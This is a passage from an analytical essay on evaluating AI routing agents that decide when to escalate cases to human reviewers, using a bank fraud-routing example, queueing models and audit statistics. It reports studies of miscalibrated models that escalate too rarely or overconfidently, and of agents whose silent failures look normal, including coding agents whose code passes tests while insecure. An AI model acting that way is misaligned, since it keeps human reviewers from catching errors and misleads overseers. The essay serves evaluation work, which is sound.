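Many agents don't use an explicit band. The language model itself decides whether to act or to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured where models draw that line. In their theory an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − c_l / c_w,

where c_l is the cost of a review and c_w the cost of a wrong decision. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. They also prove that overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the expected cost. An agent that overstates its chances by 10 points behaves as if its threshold were 65%.

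The formula has a single value for the harm of a mistake, so a routing agent has to apply it twice, once for each kind of mistake. Before routing a message as not urgent, the agent should be at least 1 − 0.5/50 = 99% sure. Before routing one as urgent, it needs to be only 1 − 0.5/1 = 50% sure. These two thresholds set the edges of the band. An agent that used 75% for both would leave messages with up to a 25% risk of fraud in the low-priority stream.

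DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four kinds of recorded decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan and whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are (for instance, that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loan), and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then fitted a line to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time:

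| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even when the hint promises perfect accuracy. None of these values is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't mention costs. But neither a model's size nor its maker predicts its threshold, so a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would suddenly get far fewer escalations. (The thresholds are rough, since several models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly with accuracy.)

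To measure the models' own confidence, the researchers removed the hint and inferred confidence from how often each model escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loans and up to 27 points too high on some comments. A model that escalates for reasons unrelated to doubt would look underconfident in this test, so a bank that can get a risk estimate from its agent should check that estimate directly.

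The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and gave them more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For the Qwen model, neither change helped much without the other. More reasoning alone made its predictions better but also made it escalate less.

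Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of a review. The model then made the cheaper choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on film preferences, which it hadn't been trained on. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a ratio of 50, this didn't affect the choice, because any accuracy in that range calls for escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

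Nobody gives a live routing agent a hint stating its accuracy, so the bank would still need calibrated risks after this training. Once it has them, a few lines of ordinary software can apply the band without any training, and the cut-offs won't change when the vendor changes the model. If the bank lets the model decide anyway, the evaluator should repeat the two-turn test with the bank's own costs, attach risks from 0.1% to 80% to the same messages, and check that the model changes its choice near 1% and near 50%. The eight models here are older or smaller than the ones companies now deploy, so their thresholds will be less useful than the method.

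### Measures that leave out the price of an error

Evaluators often score escalation by its precision (the share of escalations that were needed) and its recall (the share of needed escalations that the agent made). Atreya and colleagues report that both were above 90% for the NatWest agent. A separate language model monitors the chat and hands the customer to a person when, for example, the customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. The team tested these handovers with set trigger phrases, alongside its tests on simulated customers.

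That is a good result for recognizing explicit reasons to hand over, but it is weak evidence about doubtful cases, where nothing in the customer's words triggers a rule. Precision also depends on the share of cases that need a handoff. Suppose half of the test conversations called for a handoff and the agent got 90% of each half right, which gives a precision of 90%. If only 2% of live conversations call for a handoff, the same agent's precision would be about 16%, and reviewers would get about five needless cases for each real one.

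Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, combined the two measures into one. They took programming and database tasks and removed or garbled three to five pieces of essential information in each. An agent could ask a simulated human, which answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. The score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

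Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on these tasks, 57.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the worst, 22.3%, because it asked about only 14% of the gaps.

Ask-F1 stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything, but it gives needless and missing questions equal weight. Suppose two agents each face 100 frauds that they will misroute unless they ask a person. The first escalates 90 of the frauds and 210 harmless messages, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 30%. The second escalates 30 of the frauds and only 3 harmless messages, so its recall is 30% and its precision is about 91%. Both have an Ask-F1 of about 45%. At the bank's prices, and if reviewers make no mistakes, the first agent costs 650 units and the second about 3,517.

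In this benchmark, most gaps come to light only after the agent has started work, a feature well worth copying. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 see the task description but not the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Similarly, the reason to escalate a customer chat may first appear in the customer's fifth answer, so a test made only of opening messages would miss it.

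Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) priced escalation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their system labels online posts and videos by whether they break content rules, and a small second model predicts whether each label is right. They priced a review by the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and an error by the business a platform loses when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so it is worth paying for only when the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The bank's ratio is 0.01 for missed frauds. The researchers also left out harm to the people who see a violent video, and they gave the same price to leaving a harmful post up and taking a harmless one down.

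Their cost formula correctly leaves out the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, but then subtracts that cost again. Anyone reusing the formula should correct this. For GPT-4o mini on text posts, they report that the total fell from $127 with no reviews to $38 with 148 reviews, but at their ratio the reviews alone would cost about $80. If each error is counted once, the total is about $123, only about $4 less than with no reviews. The second model is still clearly better than the simple confidence rules they compared it with. It caught about 100 of the 150 errors, as the best simple rule did, but needed 148 reviews instead of 331. On the corrected count, that simple rule costs about $219, far more than having no reviews.

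*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports another rule that did worse than never escalating. The system it tests passes hard questions from a small language model to a larger one, not to a person. On school math problems, a rule that looked up similar past questions and used the default cut-off of 0.5 made the right decision 73% of the time. Never escalating was right 80% of the time, because only a fifth of the questions needed it. Never escalating looks good on accuracy, as does marking nothing urgent, so this result doesn't prove that the rule was useless, but it does show that a cut-off should be based on the costs instead of a default setting.

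Pishehvar and colleagues also compared their signals with a crude measure of how hard each question looked. On simple arithmetic, counting digits and operations predicted the small model's mistakes as well as asking it each question ten times and measuring how much its answers differed. The bank should likewise compare its agent with a simple rule, such as escalating any message that mentions a transfer and a phone call.

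A person can't always settle a case that the agent is unsure about. In the math test, the disagreement signal predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUC of 0.87, but predicted whether escalating would fix them with an AUC of only 0.73, because the larger model often failed too. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap when the extra help came from teams of AI agents (*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, 2026). At the bank, a review wouldn't help with the six missed frauds that the investigators' panel also judged not urgent. Bachar and colleagues had their model indicate whether it lacked evidence or the policy didn't cover the case. If the bank's agent gave such a reason, the bank could send the case to someone who can act on it.

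Yang and colleagues also count missed and needless escalations separately, which is clearer than a single score. A simple rule based on difficulty missed needed escalations on 27.4% of problems and escalated needlessly on 12.5%. A language model making the same choice missed fewer, at 18.0%, but escalated needlessly on 33.3%. A bank that knows what each kind of error costs it can use these rates to choose between the two methods.

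### The queue for human review

Reviewers have limited time, so each escalated case delays the ones behind it, and money may be leaving a customer's account during the wait. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per message on average and could clear 800 messages in the time it takes 10,000 to arrive. By the waiting formula used earlier for the urgent queue, the average wait is 11 minutes if the agent escalates 550 of the 10,000 messages and 45 minutes if it escalates 720.

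*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) models when an agent should escalate a case, taking into account the extra waiting this causes for later cases. In the main simulations, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and the reviewers finish a case in about a third of the rounds. If reviews were instant, the agent should escalate any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the queue, the cut-off never rises above about 69%, and it falls as the backlog grows.

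If the agent in this model doesn't escalate, it must accept its own answer. A routing agent has a safer option, which is to send the message to the urgent queue. If a backlog raises the cost of a review from 0.5 to 0.8 units, the bank's band (with perfect reviewers) narrows to between 1.6% and 20%. Messages with a 30% risk then go straight to the urgent queue. The evaluator can test this by giving the agent the same messages with a short and a long backlog. The stated risk should stay the same, and only the decision to escalate should change.

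The evaluator should also find out what happens to a message that no reviewer opens. After a fixed time, it should be sorted by the two-way threshold, with anything above 2% going to the urgent queue. A bank may be able to hold outgoing payments in the meantime, which makes the wait much less harmful.

Several agents may share one reviewer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled agents that can question a person, search for the answer themselves or continue with other work. They proved that no method that scores each task separately always puts the waiting questions in the best order. In one of their examples, task A is very urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, whose agent can't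 find the answer alone, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

Their policy accounts for how the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. In the best solutions, agents often ask early, keep searching while they wait, and withdraw the question if they find the answer. An agent in a customer chat could do the same by escalating a doubtful message and continuing to question the customer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also supports asking early, because help is worth most before the agent has done anything it can't undo.

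Both queue models assume that the reviewer always answers correctly, but the reviewer's mistakes shrank the bank's band more than anything else did.

### Reviewers who follow the agent's label

People tend to accept what an automated system suggests even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlook problems the system fails to flag and also act on its wrong advice. Evidence from medical diagnosis with AI is similar, although the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became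 less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. It also describes approval fatigue, where people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. This position paper draws mostly on studies of other tasks, so it doesn't establish how large the effect will be among a bank's reviewers. But those reviewers work under conditions that encourage automatic approval. If the bank sends 550 messages to review and 20 report fraud, a reviewer who approves "not urgent" every time will be right 96% of the time.

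The escalation band makes this worse because, with perfect reviewers, the agent escalates only messages with a fraud risk below 50%. If the screen shows the agent's most likely answer, reviewers will see "probably not fraud" on every message in the queue, including the fraudulent ones.

If this label raises the reviewers' miss rate from 10% to 30%, the band shrinks to between 1.4% and 3.1%. Nearly all the other cases the bank now escalates would be better sent straight to the urgent queue.

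The bank can measure the effect with an experiment:

1. Take at least 120 past frauds that the agent would escalate, and mix them into a much larger number of ordinary messages. Reviewers who know that half the messages are frauds will read more carefully than they do at work.
2. For each message, choose at random whether the reviewer sees the agent's label. No reviewer should see the same message twice.
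3. Compare the share of frauds that reviewers miss with and without the label. With 60 frauds in each group, the bank has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%. Smaller effects need more cases.
4. On some ordinary messages, show a wrong "urgent" label, to see whether reviewers also follow mistakes in that direction.

If the agent's risk label turns out to mislead reviewers, they can choose a route before seeing it. The agent can still save them time by listing facts, such as the last five payments and what the customer said about each. These facts may also steer the reviewer, so the bank should test that version too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that is usually but not always right, and stresses how hard it is to give them useful help.

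Reviewers also need a real opportunity to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes outputs known to be wrong, and warns against letting overrides count against reviewers who are measured on speed. A bank that pays reviewers per message closed should expect them to agree with the agent often.

### When the handover comes too late

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that took the simpler ones. The agent took 11,069 chats. A monitoring program handed a chat to the worker if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also take over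 at any time.

The researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish:

| How the chat reached a person | Chats | Length | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program found the request beyond the agent | 4,879 | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
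| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| It never did | 3,874 | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.86 |

So people rescued the chats that had exceeded the agent's abilities, though this took some extra time. They did badly with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats, the workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and made less effort to ask questions or offer solutions. The handover also came later in those chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these conversations as beyond repair and gave up.

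Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because Alibaba randomized the workers but not the reason for a handover. The matched chats resemble the escalated ones in topic, customer and worker, but their customers weren't selected for being angry, and angry customers give low ratings whoever helps them. Workers may also have stepped in early on chats that looked easy to save. To isolate the effect of timing, a company could make the frustration alarm go off at a lower level of frustration in a random half of chats, then compare the two halves, including chats that were never escalated.

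Pay may also have contributed. Workers received a quality bonus for the chats they handled alone, while pay for the simpler chats depended on volume.

Customer ratings don't measure urgency, so these findings don't give a miss rate for fraud reviewers. They do show that the help customers get after a person takes over can vary widely. The bank should report its reviewers' results separately for each reason for escalation and for early and late handovers. In a late handover, a customer who has already told a chatbot three times that money is disappearing may be angry, brief and hard to question.

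The experiment also found a benefit in chats the agent didn't handle. Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. An evaluation limited to escalated cases would not have measured this benefit.

### Score the agent and its reviewers as one system

A vendor may count every escalated fraud as caught, but the money is safe only if a reviewer then chooses the urgent route in time. Suppose the bank runs its 200 past frauds and 500 ordinary messages through the agent and real reviewers:

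| | Past frauds | Ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent routes as urgent | 130 | 10 |
| Agent escalates | 50 | 30 |
| Agent routes as not urgent | 20 | 460 |
| Reviewers mark urgent in time | 38 of 50 | 3 of 30 |

The agent and reviewers together caught 168 of the 200 frauds (130 + 38), or 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 88%. The vendor could claim a sensitivity of 90% by counting only the 20 frauds that the agent let through as misses.

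The evaluator can check whether the reviews were worthwhile by comparing them with sending all escalated messages straight to the urgent queue. Per 10,000 real messages, the reviews spared the fraud team about 535 false alarms, which saved about 535 units. But the bank paid 310 units for about 619 reviews and lost 300 units because 6 more frauds were missed. The reviews therefore cost 75 units more than they saved, even though the reviewers handled 65 of the 80 escalated messages correctly.

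The bank could respond by sending the riskier part of the band straight to the urgent queue, or by finding out why reviewers lost 12 of the 50 frauds. If most of the 12 sat too long in the queue, more reviewers might fix the problem. If the reviewers opened them promptly and agreed with a label that said "probably not fraud", extra staff would make the same mistake, so the bank should change the screen first.

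## Find the misses that routing hides

We know about all 20 frauds that Agent A missed, because we invented them. A real bank investigates the 600 messages that the agent marked urgent and learns which were fraud, but nobody investigates the other 9,400. If four of the 20 victims later complain, the bank knows of 84 frauds, of which the agent caught 80. The agent's sensitivity appears to be 95%, although it is really 80%.

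### Where missed cases go

The 20 missed frauds might end like this (the numbers are invented):

| What happened after the agent marked the message not urgent | Frauds | Trace in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| The customer complained and the bank reopened the case | 4 | A complaint linked to the message |
| The customer reported the fraud somewhere else | 6 | A phone call or card dispute with no link to the message |
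| A clerk opened the message, trusted the label and closed it | 5 | A case closed unusually fast |
| The customer gave up | 3 | A chat that stops halfway |
| Nobody checked, and the customer never noticed | 2 | Only the payments themselves |

The six customers who reported the fraud elsewhere may have phoned the card team or gone to the police. Similarly, a hospital patient whose urgency the nurse rated too low might go home and turn up at a different hospital two days later. In these cases someone knows about the harm, but the people evaluating the agent don't.

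Customers who give up are harder to find, because the transcript of a frightened customer who stopped waiting looks much like that of a customer who got an answer and left.

A low-priority label can also make the next person look less carefully. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. Four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays with an AI system that sorted them by urgency and drafted the findings. For X-rays in the "normal" category, the median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Much of the time saved was probably typing, since a radiologist could accept a ready-made normal report.

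The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the radiologists stayed alert. It is better evidence that they were alert to findings the AI showed than to findings it left out, because a low rate of additions could mean either that the AI missed little or that the radiologists rarely looked for more. Checking which findings from the first reading disappeared from the second could help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't assess accuracy. A bank can test its clerks as already described for reviewers, by hiding the label on a random half of low-priority messages.

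Researchers have begun to study such errors in AI agents as "silent failures", in which the output looks normal and no alarm goes off. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a monitor in live use typically has no labeled failures to learn from. Most failures in the paper's collection were omissions, so a monitor had no harmful action to detect. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 recorded runs of coding agents and confirms 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but was insecure.

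Standard performance measures may do little to reveal hidden misses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of failure in live agents, in which no standard measure detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the agent's outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a single agent through eight weeks of continuous work and documents 22 silent failures, some of which lasted for weeks. The longest-lasting ones occurred where components connect, such as between the stored code and the running version, rather than inside complicated components. A routing agent could easily fail this way if another team renames the fraud queue. The agent may keep sending messages to the old name, and its log will show them as correctly routed even though nobody opens them. A daily comparison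 of the number of messages sent to each queue and the number opened there would catch this with little effort.

None of these studies tracks a routing agent, so they show what kinds of failure to look for but not how often such an agent misses urgent cases.

### Verification bias

Doctors have long had the same problem as the bank when measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests, because the patients who get a definitive check are mostly those whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that leaving out the unchecked patients can seriously bias a test's measured sensitivity and specificity, a problem called verification bias. They also showed that correcting it requires an assumption about how doctors chose the patients to check.

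In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

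The correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that people who skipped the biopsy have cancer as often as people with the same scan result who had one:

cancers with an abnormal scan = 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67

cancers with a normal scan = 400 × 5/40 = 50

sensitivity = 67 / (67 + 50) ≈ 57%.

The effect can be large in real data too. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

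The correction works if the first test alone determined who got the definitive check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if doctors also used other information about the patient, the disease rate among checked patients no longer represents the rate among unchecked ones.

Complaints violate this assumption. Suppose 40 customers in the low-priority stream complain, and the bank investigates them all and finds the four frauds. If the bank treats those 40 as typical of the stream, it will estimate 9,400 × 4/40 = 940 missed frauds and a sensitivity of about 8%. The true sensitivity is 80%, so this estimate is much further off than the 95% the bank would get by ignoring the unchecked messages.

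The bank could apply the correction separately to customers who complained and customers who didn't. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* takes a similar approach for people who had three screening tests, applying the correction within each combination of results. But the bank would need to check some customers who didn't complain, and it hasn't checked any.

### Selective labels

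Machine learning researchers call the wider problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes people see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm with judges, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Child-abuse hotlines are closer to routing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that outcomes are visible only for calls that a worker selects for investigation.

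Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants while a strict one releases 80%. The evaluator takes the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and has the algorithm "jail" the riskiest until only 80% of that judge's defendants remain free. The evaluator then counts how many of those still free failed to return to court and compares that with the strict judge's figure. Nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, but the method can't show what would happen if a judge released more than 90%.

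The bank could do something similar by sending a random half of its messages through Agent B, which marks more of them urgent. Per 10,000 messages, investigators would confirm about 95 frauds with Agent B and 80 with Agent A, so Agent A must miss at least 15. The bank would still not know about the five frauds that Agent B misses.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives this approach a more rigorous statistical basis. It too is most useful when cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. Copies of one model with the same threshold make nearly the same choices, so a bank that runs a single agent has to introduce differences in those choices deliberately.

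Other corrections require the recorded data to include everything that influenced both the earlier decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticizes existing methods for assuming this, since a judge may notice something in court that isn't in any file. Without that assumption, an evaluator may get only a range of possible values, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). An exact estimate also requires every kind of case to have had some chance of being checked.

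A routing agent that works alone decides only from data that the bank stores, so it has no private knowledge of this sort. But it never sends an investigator a message with a stated risk of 0.01%, so those messages are never checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem with people, where cases that look obviously safe to them never appear in the labeled data. No formula can supply the missing labels, so the bank has to check some of the messages that the agent would not send.

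### What a random audit can show

An audit sample is a set of messages that the bank draws at random from a stream and checks in full, whatever the agent decided. Because the selection is random, the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction holds.

Suppose the bank checks 5% of the 9,400 low-priority messages, or 470. Each missed fraud it finds stands for 20 in the whole stream. With 20 real misses, these are the likely results:

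| Misses found among 470 | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 40 | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 60 | 57% |

More than a third of the time, the audit finds no misses. Even then, by the 3/n rule from the calibration check, there could be up to about 60 misses (9,400 × 3/470), so the agent's sensitivity could be as low as 80/140, or 57%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that "an independent audit found no missed frauds" even if the agent misses two frauds in five.

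Cronin and Vickers warn of the same instability in medicine. In their cancer example, if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have risen from 77% to 87%. They also reexamined a published study of a self-collected swab for cervical cancer, which had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The swab had missed no cases among the women whom doctors had examined in full, but a single miss would have lowered the result to 70%.

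A larger audit is more likely to find misses, but the bank must check about 1,300 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20. It can also pool audits from several batches if neither the agent nor the mix of messages changes. After ten batches of 10,000 messages, with 470 checks in each, it would expect to find about 10 misses. Finding 10 would give an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 89%.

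A full review should cover the account as well as the message. In the earlier example, the panel of investigators judged only 9 of the 20 missed messages urgent from what was known when they arrived, so an auditor who only rereads messages would overlook many of the misses. The bank should check the account straight away, while it may still be possible to stop a payment, and again a month later.

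### The elusion test

Lawyers do much the same with documents. In a large lawsuit, software often helps decide which documents are relevant, and lawyers may never read the rest. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the unread documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of all the unread documents that is relevant.

For Agent A, elusion is 20 in 9,400, or 0.21%. Elusion is 100% minus the negative predictive value, so it looks small for any agent when urgent cases are rare. The bank should always convert it into a number of missed frauds and compare that with the number caught.

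Legal teams came to favor samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. That margin would be useless at the bank, where 2% of the low-priority stream is 188 messages, more than the total number of frauds. But 2 points is the worst case, and the margin is narrower when misses are rare. If the bank checked 2,399 messages and found five frauds, the stream would likely contain between 8 and 42 misses in total, for a sensitivity between 66% and 91%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly concludes that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

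Lawyers can also tolerate misses that a bank can't. In *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, Roitblat (2022) used modeling and two sets of documents to argue that missed documents rarely contain a topic that the lawyers haven't already seen in the documents they found. A bank still needs to find every message about a known scam, because each one comes from a different victim. Since these messages often share details, the bank can look for missed ones by searching the low-priority stream for phone and account numbers from confirmed frauds.

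### Check more messages near the threshold

A random audit spends most of its checks on messages that are almost certainly harmless. The bank can instead check a larger share of the messages with higher stated risks, then correct for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weights. If a message had a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, a fraud found there counts as 20. With Agent A's risk bands, a plan might look like this:

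| Stated risk | Messages | Real misses | Messages checked | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 2% | 200 | 5 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.05% to 0.2% | 2,200 | 9 | 110 | 20 |
| Below 0.05% | 7,000 | 6 | 175 | 40 |

If the bank finds five frauds in the top band, one in the middle and none at the bottom, it estimates 5 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 25 misses.

This plan takes 485 checks, about as many as the random 5% audit, but it finds between five and six frauds on average instead of one. If a check costs £4 of staff time, either audit costs about £1,900 per 10,000 messages. If the bank acts on what it finds, the random audit would save customers about £200, and this plan would save them about £1,100.

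The uneven audit is no better at measuring the total number of misses, though. Either estimate is typically off by about 20 misses, because 15 of Agent A's 20 misses have stated risks below 0.2%. More than half the time, the uneven audit finds only the five frauds near the threshold and estimates a sensitivity of 94%. If 15 of the 20 misses were in the top band instead, the typical error would fall to about 11. The bank can't know in advance where its misses are, so it should keep a good number of checks at the bottom of the scale.

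### Second opinions, planted cases and later records

In blind second routing, another person or a different model routes a sample of messages without seeing the agent's decision, and an investigator settles the disagreements. If the second router is a model, the bank can run it on every message and pay people to read only the disagreements, but even that can be expensive. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, describes a study of AI as a second reader of 5,965 brain scans. The AI would have sent 372 scans back to a radiologist and changed two reports, which is 186 rereads per change. At the bank's price of half a unit per review, 186 rereads would cost 93 units, more than the 50 units a missed fraud costs.

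A second router can't reveal the frauds that both routers miss. There is a standard way to estimate them:

total frauds = (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both.

If each router catches 80 frauds and 64 are the same, the formula correctly estimates a total of 100. But it assumes that the routers' errors are unrelated. If they miss mostly the same frauds and 75 of their catches overlap, the formula gives about 85. The routers have already found 85 between them, so the bank would conclude that it had caught every fraud when it had missed 15.

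Planted cases test the whole chain. The bank writes fraud messages, sends them from test accounts, and records whether and how soon each one reaches an investigator. This reveals problems that a test of the agent alone would miss, such as a renamed queue or a clerk who trusts the label. Writing convincing cases takes time, and investigators lose some time on them. Someone must also be able to cancel a planted case before it delays real ones.

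Planted cases reveal only the failures that somebody thought to plant. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a detector for silent failures in an agent that extracts data from technical datasheets. The researchers created failures by withholding tools that the agent should have used, and the detector found all of them with three models. But the detector's rules check whether the agent used those same tools, so the perfect score is little evidence that it would catch other failures, as the paper acknowledges. The bank should therefore have people outside the team that built the agent write the planted messages, and keep the results out of its estimate of sensitivity.

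Linked follow-up connects each low-priority message to what later happened to the customer or patient. A bank can look for card disputes, phone calls and closed accounts within 30 days, and a hospital can look for return visits, admissions and deaths. Once the records are linked, the check covers every low-priority message rather than a sample. But joining the records takes work, using them requires legal permission, and the results take a month.

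In the bank's example, follow-up would find the four complaints and also the six frauds that customers reported to another team, if all six reports reached the bank in some form. The apparent sensitivity would fall from 95% to 89% (80/90). Follow-up would still miss the customers who never noticed the fraud and most of those who gave up.

It also finds harm unrelated to the message. If one customer in a thousand suffers an unrelated fraud in any given month, about nine of the 9,400 will look like misses, so someone has to read the linked cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, face the same problem. They use deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days to look for missed heart disease in patients doctors never tested. They caution that not every missed case leads to such an event, and that some events have other causes.

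I would start with a weekly random audit and linked follow-up on all messages. The audit measures the misses, and the follow-up finds many of them at little cost per message. A few planted cases each week can show whether the queues still work. Second routing is most useful when done by a person, or by a model shown to make different mistakes from the first router.

### Missed cases wait longer

Some missed cases eventually reach the right person. The case then looks correctly handled in the final record, and only the timestamps show that it waited too long.

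Reordering makes the wait slightly worse. Suppose one team handles all messages and takes urgent ones first, without interrupting a message it has already opened. If all messages take equally long on average, a standard result in queueing theory gives

wait if not flagged = wait in order of arrival / (1 − share of staff time spent on flagged messages).

If a team is busy 90% of the time and spends five minutes on each message, messages handled in order of arrival wait 45 minutes on average. With Agent A, flagged messages take up 5.4% of the team's time, and a fraud message that the agent misses waits about 48 minutes. With Agent B, flagged messages take up 13.5%, and the wait is about 52 minutes. A fraud message that either agent catches waits about 5 minutes. Most of the harm from a miss therefore comes from the message not being moved to the front. The extra delay from flagged messages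 going ahead of it is serious only when the agent flags a large share of the work.

*Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* shows what happens when it does. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated about a million X-rays at a university hospital where only about a third showed nothing abnormal. The AI ranked eight findings, with a collapsed lung as the most urgent, and missed 18% of collapsed lungs. Times run from the X-ray to the finished report:

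| | Average, collapsed lung | Longest, collapsed lung | Average, normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
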